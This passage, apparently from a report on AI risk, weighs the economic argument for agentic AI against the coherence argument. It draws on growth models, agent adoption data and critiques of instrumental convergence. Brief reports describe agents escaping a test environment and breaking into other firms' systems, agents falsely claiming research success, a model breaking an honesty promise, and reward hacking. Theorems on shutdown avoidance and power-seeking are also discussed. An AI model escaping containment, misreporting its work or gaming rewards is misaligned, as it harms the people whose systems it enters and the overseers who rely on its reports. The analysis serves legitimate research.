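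The important difference is that the human workforce, *L*, grows by well under 1% a year, while the number of agents, *N*, can grow as fast as firms can pay for computing. Nobody knows how productive agents will be or how much computing each will need, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn from wide ranges, such as 1 to 10 for *ω*.

On average, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%, a difference of 3.8 percentage points. By 2045 Agent World's output was about 3.6 times Tool World's. A minority of runs with explosive growth pulls these averages up. The median difference in growth was 2.6 points, and an economy that grows by 4.6% a year instead of 2.0% is only about 1.65 times as large after 20 years. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of runs, though only by about 0.1 points a year. In those runs agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

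Much of the gap follows from how the model defines its two worlds. Sytsma calls Agent World's lead unsurprising, because human population growth limits Tool World by definition. The model also treats agents and people as perfect substitutes, whereas studies of today's AI suggest the two often work better together.

More importantly, the model assumes that developers have solved alignment, so agents do what people want and cause no large-scale harm. It therefore estimates the benefits of agents but sets the damage, *d* in the two-developer game, to zero. Sytsma calculates that Tool World's safety would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for its slower growth up to 2045, depending on how risk-averse society is. Sytsma considers that fairly low if the alternative might be a catastrophe, although the required value would rise if the growth gap lasted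 beyond 2045.

The model measures gains to society, but developers would keep only part of those gains. If agents added $1 trillion to a country's output and competition left their developers with 2% of it, the developers would gain $20 billion. That is a lot of money, but it could be less than the damage they expect. The model also has only one economy, so it leaves out rivals that could gain an advantage over a country that chose tools. Its biggest gains, though, came in runs where agents made up at least 90% of researchers, while economies where they made up less than a quarter gained little. If a rival used agents widely, a government that allowed them only cautiously might therefore fall almost as far behind as one that banned them.

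### Technologies that people held back

People have sometimes turned down technologies that seemed very valuable. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which someone could have expected to capture a lot of value from a technology but didn't pursue it because it would harm others. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three cases in detail. The estimates below come from the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

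| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed early experiments |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Boards take the blame for harm but not for delay |

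Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In a challenge trial, researchers infect volunteers on purpose to test a vaccine quickly. No one ran such a trial for a COVID-19 vaccine until several vaccines had passed conventional trials and been approved.

People have passed up large enough sums to refute the claim that they always build whatever is valuable. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes much of this restraint to social norms, especially where regulations back them up. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of regulators would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. Restraint can also reinforce itself. Building fewer nuclear plants meant that engineers learned less about building them cheaply, so nuclear power remained uncompetitive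 in many places. Similarly, opposition to geoengineering experiments is one reason nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, and opponents cite that lack of evidence as an argument against it.

The people who held back may not have been giving up much themselves. Cooling the planet might be worth trillions, but no company could charge everyone who benefited. Pfizer would have saved many lives by finishing its vaccine earlier, but it might not have earned much more. AI Impacts calls this uncertainty about who could capture the value the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. It expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. In the two-developer game, geoengineering has a small *g* despite its huge benefit to society. An agent that does an employee's work can have a large *g* because the employer pays for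 it directly.

Nuclear power is the best match in some ways, because utilities can sell electricity and reactors are big enough for regulators to find. But Italy's ban didn't stop France from building reactors, and the economic argument would still hold if only some countries restrained AI development. Restraint by some countries does much to reduce a danger that grows with the number of reactors, but much less if a single powerful system could threaten the whole world, as AI Impacts warns may be true of AI.

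Timing and visibility also make AI harder to hold back. Climate scientists discouraged geoengineering research when few people worked on it. After the editor of a leading journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Many researchers have already invested their careers in AI. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but they may not be able to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine.

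AI Impacts also lists cases that it has not investigated, including human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapon. One of them, chlorofluorocarbons, might be more encouraging. Manufacturers were already selling these gases, so they could clearly capture the value, yet nearly every government agreed to phase them out to protect the ozone layer. It helped that the industry could sell substitutes, and Scientist AI would need to be a similar substitute for agents. However, all these cases were found by searching for restraint, so they show that people can resist a valuable technology but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

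### Proposals to hold back AI

People who expect someone to build a dangerous machine often respond by trying to build a safer one first. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thought they should also consider trying to stop anyone from building the dangerous one. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre want to do this without giving up the benefits of AI tools. According to Sytsma's summary, Tegmark argues that controllable tools could transform health care and development without the existential risks of AGI. Aguirre would set a permanent cap on the computing power used to train any single neural network, and another on how fast it can run.

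A cap on computing is easier to enforce than a ban on agents. Large training runs need many chips, whereas anyone with access to a capable model can turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. But a cap would limit how powerful agents could become without stopping developers from building them, so it targets the fourth step of the economic argument, not the third. Its effect would also weaken as researchers found ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, unless governments kept lowering the cap.

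In 2026, people inside the leading companies began calling for limits on the speed of AI development. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, but by June it was calling for a globally coordinated agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories in early August, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

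The letter's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked governments to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. The signers said that intense competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this a classic prisoner's dilemma. The article also listed as obstacles the share of American wealth that depends on AI stocks and the fear that China would take the lead.

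The letter is evidence against Karnofsky's view of a year earlier, because many people at several rival companies say in it that they want a way to slow down together. It is weaker evidence about the companies, because signing a letter is easy and employees don't decide what their employers build. A developer that wanted to race could also support coordination in public while expecting it to fail. The steps companies take without waiting for their rivals are better evidence of what they intend.

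In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Outside evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step but said the other two required coordination. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would divide the steps this way, because letting evaluators in does it little harm, while slowing down alone could lose it the lead. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

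In the race model, knowing more about rivals' capabilities makes teams less careful. But a company can't confidently keep an agreement unless it knows whether its rivals are keeping it too. Evaluators might provide that information without making companies less careful if they report on safety practices but keep capabilities confidential.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the plan, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of the company that was winning. Karpf wants regulation to change what the market rewards, as the fine does in the two-developer game. The government's first response was milder. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that President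 Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the end of September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Such an accord doesn't change the payoffs much, because a company that breaks it loses little except reputation.

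Amodei thinks reputation can do more than such a comparison suggests. In November 2026, he described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. Those companies often then become more interested in the practice. This "race to the top" adds a reward for restraint. However, it works best for a company at the front, and Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

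The November essay proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors without people), and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

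Companies have shown some restraint without a law requiring it. Altman said that OpenAI paused model training after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems in July. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed training. These decisions show that a frontier company can accept a delay when it sees a serious danger, even while its competitors keep working. But neither company stopped selling agents, and none of Amodei's five principles would require either to do so.

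## What companies have built and customers have used

Companies have now sold AI agents for long enough to test two predictions from the early debate. In 2012, Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", while Gwern expected people to turn tools into agents because agents would be worth more. One reader of the 2023 forum post *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was winning because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

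At the time, that was mostly a judgement about what developers were trying to do. There is now much evidence about what they sold and how people use it.

### From chatbots to always-on assistants

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. It answered questions and drafted text, and the user decided what to do with the result. This was close to what Karnofsky had imagined, although ChatGPT couldn't show the calculation behind its answers. People had already tried to turn language models into agents. In June 2020, someone took only a few weeks to connect OpenAI's models to a command line, where they could run programs. By 2023, OpenAI had added plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web and run code, and hobbyists were experimenting with AutoGPT. These first agents disappointed people because, although Tallinn's loop was easy to write, the models weren't yet reliable enough to get much done with it.

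*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes OpenAI's first agent, Operator, which was released in January 2025 and used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling. In May, OpenAI released Codex, which carried out multi-step software tasks. The company had already divided the future of AI into five stages, where the third is systems that act for a user over several days and the fifth is systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. So OpenAI was planning to build agents before it had any sales figures for them.

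In late 2026 the leading companies began selling personal agents that run all the time. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*). OpenAI introduced Dots on 29 September, and *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) described it as a rival to Muse. Three launches in about six weeks fit the idea that companies fear losing customers to each other, though the technology may also have become good enough for all three at about the same time.

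OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots as assistants that take on "ongoing responsibilities" and look for ways to help before the user asks. Each Dot has its own computer in the cloud. A Dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request. It might also help someone build a website for a small business and then keep looking for customers as the business grows.

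OpenAI announced Dots less than a day after delaying a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Dots ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI didn't treat the step from chatbot to always-on agent as a reason to delay it too.

### How much autonomy the products allow

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely available agents, which they selected from 95 candidates using criteria applied as of 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls (requests to another program, such as a search or a change to a file) by itself. It also had to work from a general goal without step-by-step instructions, change something outside the conversation, and adapt to new tasks. They excluded products that do only one kind of work, such as assistants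 that can only write code. They recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent, mostly from public documents, but didn't test the agents.

The autonomy ratings run from 1 to 5 according to the user's role: operator at level 1, collaborator at 2, consultant at 3, approver at 4 and observer at 5.

| Kind of agent | Number | Usual level | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant with tools | 12 | 1–3 | Gives an instruction, waits for the agent to act, then gives another |
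| Browser agent | 5 | 4–5 | Sets a task and often has little chance to step in before the end |
| Business agent, during design | 13 | 1–2 | Chooses what will start the agent and what it may do |
| Business agent, once running | The same 13 | 3–5 | Often nothing, since an email or a change in a database starts it |

Of the 30 agents, 24 first appeared or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Some of these were older chatbots, including ChatGPT, which now ranges from level 1, when it answers a question as a tool, to level 4, when it acts on websites as an agent.

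Companies have kept human approval mainly for the steps where a mistake would do the most harm. ChatGPT's agent asks before it pays for anything, and several browser agents stop for logins and payments but not for ordinary clicks. A firm that kept only the checks that save more than they cost would do roughly the same. But Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, proceeds without such approvals, and four agents that run on their own have no documented way for the user to stop them.

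Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so Barak was right that many agents would rely on a few predictors for their intelligence. But the Index can't show what share of AI use is agentic, because Staufer and colleagues included only agents. The Index also records how much autonomy a product allows, which may be more than its customers want.

### How much autonomy users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent. It also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on its models, but could examine each call only by itself. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented staff from reading it.

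A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, after which the figure fell somewhat as large numbers of new users arrived. The rise was steady and didn't jump when Anthropic released better models, so Anthropic thinks part of it came from users learning to trust the agent and giving it harder work.

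Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Karnofsky had said in 2012 that people could stop reviewing steps that had proved reliable, and many of these users seem to have done so. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for less experienced users. They approved fewer steps in advance and instead watched the agent and stepped in. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it technical information it lacked.

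The comparison between new and experienced users probably exaggerates how much any one person's trust grows. Someone who dislikes leaving an agent alone may stop using it long before session 750, so the people who remain would be more trusting even if nobody's trust had grown. Even experienced users kept some manual approval in up to 60% of their sessions.

Claude Code also limits its own autonomy. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, and about a third of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains it to stop and ask. A customer who wants good software may well prefer an agent that asks which database to use over one that guesses and works for another hour.

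In the wider sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, as we would expect from Gwern's argument about slow people.

The 73% is a share of calls, so it could overstate how many agents are supervised. If one supervised coding agent makes 90 calls and ten unsupervised email agents make one call each, a person is involved in 90% of the calls, but ten of the eleven agents work alone. Software work accounts for nearly half of the calls in the sample and tends to involve long sequences of them. The figure could also understate human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later in a way that Anthropic can't see.

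### Code that AI writes and people steer

Programmers have taken up agents faster than any other large group. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests (proposed code changes) in September 2026 on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March.

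Agents drafted about six times as many pull requests in September as in March. The figures imply that other pull requests also increased, from roughly 90 million to perhaps 160 million, so agents had not simply taken over a fixed amount of work. Some of these other requests may also contain code that people generated with agents on their own computers and then submitted themselves.

Google says AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*.

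GitHub's and Google's figures don't measure how much AI does alone. Google's developers review the code that AI generates, and people can still reject a pull request. AI can also write code while a person directs the work, so to measure autonomy, a company has to count the changes that nobody directed.

Google's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, concluded that some parts of the company's AI research were becoming automated but that humans remained involved. It found no significant acceleration of the research as a whole.

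By late November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent progress. He is describing AI that *helps* scientists design, train and debug its successors, so his statement is closer to the safety report's than it seems. Still, it is hard to see how a major factor in faster progress could produce no significant acceleration. The safety report is probably the better guide to the situation in October because it came from an assessment rather than an interview, but things may have changed since then.

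AI generates three quarters of Google's new code, but people still review that code and take part in the research. Customers who mainly want to save typing could stop at this level of automation. None of these figures shows how often people have gone further and let AI choose what to change.

### Why many customers hold back

Other businesses have adopted agents much more slowly. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, which found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. But according to McKinsey figures collected by Digital Applied (2026), only 23% of organisations were expanding their use of an agent system anywhere in the business, and no more than 10% were doing so in any single department. By comparison, 88% used AI of some kind. Digital Applied also cites a 2026 Gartner survey in which 17% had deployed agents.

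Some of what companies call agents would not count as agents in this report. Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, a survey of 740 senior executives at large companies, found that 51% said they had agents in regular use, but only 24% had deployed anything that met the survey's definition of a true agent. Sinequa sells AI software, so it may benefit from telling customers they have further to go.

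The research firm Forrester found that many companies want the benefits of agents but few are getting them. Its report *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* advises companies to start with bounded tasks that need approval and can be reversed, and to allow more autonomy only when the controls have been shown to work. It also warns that adding agents to procedures designed for people saves time on individual tasks without changing much else. For example, drafting a contract in a minute makes little difference if the contract still has to wait a week for a committee.

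Long runs can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. At that rate, a researcher would use $5.75 million over 250 working days. The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but failed about 75% of complex tasks in one area of programming. OpenAI said humans were still central to its work.

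Failures raise the price of every success. If a customer can repeat a failed run, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

average cost of a finished task = (cost of a run + cost of checking it) / *p*.

Suppose an agent's run costs $500, checking the result costs $100, and a person would charge $1,000 for the same work. At a success rate of 46%, a finished task costs about $1,304, so the agent is too expensive. At 80%, the cost falls to $750 and the agent is cheaper than the person, even though the price of computing hasn't changed. This assumes that checking catches every failure, which may be optimistic. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. They answer the title's question "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain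 after using thousands of dollars of computing.

High costs may not last, as OpenAI's Dots shows. OpenAI first offered it mainly to customers on its more expensive plans. Sam Altman said that it needed a lot of computing and that a small launch would help the company learn how people used it (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Nine weeks later, on 2 December, OpenAI included it in the $20-a-month plan at no extra cost and credited improvements in efficiency. Customers can let Dots make purchases, but they must still approve each one.

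### How the two predictions did

Karnofsky was right that a highly capable general system could be a tool. For about two years after ChatGPT appeared, the best-known AI products mostly gave answers and left people to act on them. He deserves credit for taking seriously a gap between intelligence and agency that many people who worried about AI had not expected. But if by "default" he meant where the technology would settle, he was wrong, because the companies with the most capable models have since developed their tools into products that act.

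Developers have moved in the direction Gwern predicted, giving systems that could only answer questions tools, memory and longer tasks, though no law or theory forced them to. *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* (Montti, September 2026) describes Google making the same change. Data on Claude Code also support the mechanism Gwern proposed, since people stop requiring approvals as the work gets longer and more familiar.

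The stronger part of Gwern's prediction, that agents would be more valuable than tools, is harder to assess. Agents are offered alongside chatbots, often within the same product, and have not replaced them. Far more companies use AI in some form than use agents. A subscriber who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT might be paying for Dots or for help with an essay. The prediction also set no deadline, so every new agent counted in its favour, while a year without good agents didn't count against it. A fairer test would be whether customers who have tried both keep choosing the agent when it costs more.

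Agents now work alone for a few minutes, ask a question, and stop before spending money, a form that neither prediction covered in much detail. Most of today's products display some plans and carry out others, and the user can change the share of each.

### What the sales figures leave open

A product can be a successful agent without the qualities that make agents dangerous. The AI Agent Index requires a system to pursue a general goal through a few steps of its own choosing. A system can do this without understanding what power is or how to keep it, so it could easily fail Carlsmith's test of strategic awareness. An agent that updates a sales database whenever an email arrives is at level 5, the highest level of autonomy, but it doesn't need to plan for anything beyond the database.

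Dots and Muse come closer to the kind of system described in the last step of the economic argument, because they are meant to take responsibility for something over weeks or months, rather than the single day of Shah's planner. Companies clearly expect people to pay for this. But a system can be responsible for something for months without having a goal that it would defend for months. If the user says to stop looking for flats, a well-behaved assistant stops, and we can't tell from a company's sales figures whether the assistant would have preferred to continue.

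Experiments haven't settled whether language models choose as if they maximise expected utility. Hadfield and Koh cite several which found that models roughly do, and another that cast doubt on whether models have stable preferences at all. They consider the evidence insufficient even for the models of 2025, and warn that it may not apply to later ones.

Readers of the 2023 forum post argued about the same problem using an old thought experiment, in which a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room to make sure the cauldron is full. One reader pointed out that a language model in a robot would probably just fill the cauldron, and stop if asked. Another thought this was because the models had learned from human language what such requests mean. The products sold since then mostly support these two readers, since few customers would use an assistant that carried out requests in such harmful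 ways. However, this evidence only covers agents that developers trained to be helpful with ordinary tasks. A third reader objected that the behavior of these models wouldn't matter if someone trained a much more desperate planner.

The figures also mix what customers want with what companies have decided to supply. OpenAI turned Dots on by default for its largest business customers and added it to an existing subscription at no extra charge, so the number of people with access would mainly show how widely OpenAI chose to offer it. The number who regularly gave their Dot work to do would be better evidence of demand, though some of them would be trying it out of curiosity. Companies may be spending ahead of demand to win a market that turns out to be smaller than they expect. This makes little difference at first to whether agents will exist, because companies will have built them even if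 their forecasts were wrong. It would matter in a few years, when investors expected a return.

It is hardest to tell from the record how long people will keep supervising agents. The present mixture of tool and agent might be stable if people supervise because they value control, but if they supervise because agents make mistakes, it will fade as the mistakes become rarer. Anthropic's own use of Claude Code suggests the second explanation. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also believes that its models could already handle more autonomy than users give them. It notes that one model could succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even very long turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. These figures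 aren't directly comparable, since the first is how long a person would need and the second is how long the agent ran.

Agents have improved since those measurements. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". A customer deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work faces a smaller version of this problem, because the agent's mistakes are often hardest to spot on the tasks where it has become good enough to leave alone. Some customers will check more carefully, while others will see fewer mistakes and assume the agent is making fewer.

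## Whether the change of argument weakens or strengthens the case for AI risk

The boom in commercial agents is good evidence for the economic argument. It has little bearing on the coherence argument, which is about what any sufficiently capable system must be like, whatever companies choose to sell. People use both arguments to support the same step in the case for AI risk, that powerful systems will pursue goals, but the arguments otherwise have little in common.

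| | Coherence argument | Economic argument |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity or likelihood | Capable AI must be an agent | Developers will very probably build agents |
| Systems covered | Every sufficiently capable system | Systems that developers build as agents, and any that become agents in training |
| Kind of agent | A utility maximiser | A system that pursues tasks as persistently as buyers want, or as training happens to make it |
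| Evidence that could count against it | An error in the reasoning, or a highly capable system without goals | Customers who prefer tools, a cheaper alternative, or developers who hold back |
| Remedy | Give the agent the right goal | Give the agent the right goal, build something else, or change the incentives |

The case for AI risk is only slightly weaker without the claim of necessity. A forecast supports it nearly as well as a proof would, if the forecast is likely enough. In Carlsmith's estimate, raising the probability of the incentive premise from 80% to 100% would add only 1.3 percentage points to the overall risk.

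The range of systems each argument covers matters more, especially to a careful developer. If the coherence argument were right, a company that tried to build a harmless question-answering system would end up with an agent once the system was capable enough. On the economic argument, the company can get the system it intended unless training accidentally produces an agent, and its main worry is the agents that other people build.

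It is hard to say what would count against the coherence argument, apart from a flaw in its logic. Language models became very capable while doing little more than answering questions, which looks like a counterexample, but a defender can reply that they were not yet capable enough for the argument to apply. Supporters of the economic argument can also say it is too early to judge, because they rarely specify when agents should have outcompeted other AI systems. Still, it would count against the economic argument if agents kept losing customers, or if a system like Scientist AI did the same work for less money.

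The kind of agent matters most for the later premises about danger, and the remedy matters most for what people should do.

### The loss of the utility maximiser

Suppose a shop's delivery system is a utility maximiser whose utility depends only on punctuality. It would seize a rival's vans to become even slightly more punctual, because nothing else affects its utility. Instrumental convergence then seems to follow directly.

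The economic argument shows only that customers will pay for punctual deliveries, and Grace's objection was based on this limit. The later premises therefore need their own support, and in this respect the change of argument weakens the case for risk. Grace defends a weaker coherence argument, in which coherence is one force pushing systems towards goals. This would restore some of the lost support if that force were strong.

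However, the older argument would have shown less than it seemed to. A system can maximise expected utility and still give enormous weight to other people's property. The four conditions in Bales's version restrict how a system's preferences fit together, but not what it prefers. The delivery system in the example was dangerous because it had a single concern, and no coherence theorem shows that a capable AI would have only one.

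In *Artificial Intelligence*, their survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) treat usefulness and coherence as separate grounds for expecting AI to have goals, and regard the debate over both as unsettled. They also discuss the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's point that safety depends on the goals future systems will actually have. For example, money might help with most possible goals but not with the ones developers train into their products.

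The economic argument has an advantage because the market provides some information about the goals AI systems will have. That information isn't all reassuring, since companies want market share and governments want military advantage. Bales and colleagues mention that people might deliberately give AI systems goals that involve seeking power. Such systems would seek power because people told them to, even if instrumental convergence were false.

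### Thorstad's criticism of instrumental convergence

When David Thorstad reviewed Carlsmith's report, he gave the incentive premise only 20%, the lowest figure of any reviewer. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, leaves that premise alone and attacks the reasons for thinking that agents would seek power once they exist. The paper separates three claims that people often run together:

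- Goal realisation: certain things, such as money and survival, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The case for existential risk depends on the last claim, but most arguments for instrumental convergence directly support only the first. Thorstad gives the example of refusing to rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught. The money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter to Thorstad too. An agent with several values may refuse a large gain in one if it means sacrificing the others.

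This objection also applies to utility maximisers, since a maximiser's utility function could include fairness. So the gap Thorstad identifies existed before the argument for agency changed. The economic argument makes the gap easier to see, because nobody assumes that a commercial product has only one value.

One way to fill the gap is to argue that training will give AI systems the wrong values. Thorstad agrees that it will, to some degree. But an AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have the wrong values without being dangerous. A catastrophe requires a much larger error, such as giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity. The known errors are much smaller. In one example, researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering the plants. In another,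 an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

Thorstad thinks that such mistakes are less likely in systems with a broad understanding of what people want. To illustrate this, Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

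This is weak evidence, because it shows what a model writes when someone asks it an obvious moral question. A system can understand a rule and still break it. The late copy of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested could keep its promise of honesty, but usually broke it unless it had learned that its grader rewarded honesty. Still, breaking a promise to a supervisor is very far from disempowering humanity, and Thorstad is right that the jump needs an argument.

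### Counting the goals that favour survival

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that agents tend to seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021, which compares how many ways of valuing outcomes favour each option. A simplified example shows the idea. An agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between two others. Someone assigns the values 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. There are six ways to do this, and in four of them the agent gets the best outcome by staying on. If staying on gave it a choice of nine outcomes, it would favour staying on in 90% of the possible assignments. In general the share is

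*n* / (*n* + 1),

where *n* is the number of outcomes available to an agent that stays on.

Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 outcomes and the rest of the world has two, 98% of assignments favour Dreamland. If the counting argument is a good guide to behaviour, developers have an easy way to make agents safe. But if a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting states doesn't predict what it will do, and the original result about shutdown doesn't either.

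The more basic objection is that agents don't get their values at random. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of possible value assignments that favour a crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one. An agent's likely behaviour depends on how its upbringing, or training in the case of an AI, produces its values.

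Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. An agent that wanted to keep its options open might even want people around, because a world without them offers fewer opportunities for interaction, a point Thorstad takes from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow.

The objection to counting convincingly shows that a general theorem cannot replace evidence about training, but it doesn't show that agents will be safe. Bales and colleagues note that the same point applies to some sceptics, including Gallow, whose negative results also assume random desires. The experiments on reward-seeking probably provide better evidence, since they examine motives that training has strengthened.

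### When seeking power pays

Tarsney replied to an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism by defending a limited form of instrumental convergence. He measures power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that an agent can bring about. Suppose situation A offers every distribution that situation B does, and some others. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely to choose A than B, because its favourite option may be among the extra ones, and its best option in A is always at least as good as its best in B. If A extends the range in every direction, as a general resource like money might, the agent is almost certain to choose A.

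Survival fits this account quite well, because a surviving agent can do nothing, as a destroyed agent must, or it can act. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it.

But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One situation lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table gives the best expected score on a scale from 0 to 1.

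| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome and is happy with the other nine | 1 | 0.92 |
| Wants one outcome and doesn't care for the other nine | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the first situation, and the one that is hard to please prefers the second. Nobody can say which kind of power an agent will seek without knowing something about its goals.

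The problem largely disappears when an agent could get nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is attractive whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be most predictive where an agent has a good chance of getting such power, unless it already expects a very good outcome without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to try. The theory may predict little in a world of many competing powers, where nobody can hope for nearly absolute power.

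A simple calculation puts these conditions together. Suppose an agent scores 1 if it gains absolute power, 0 if it tries and fails, and *u* if it doesn't try. If its chance of success is *p*, trying pays when

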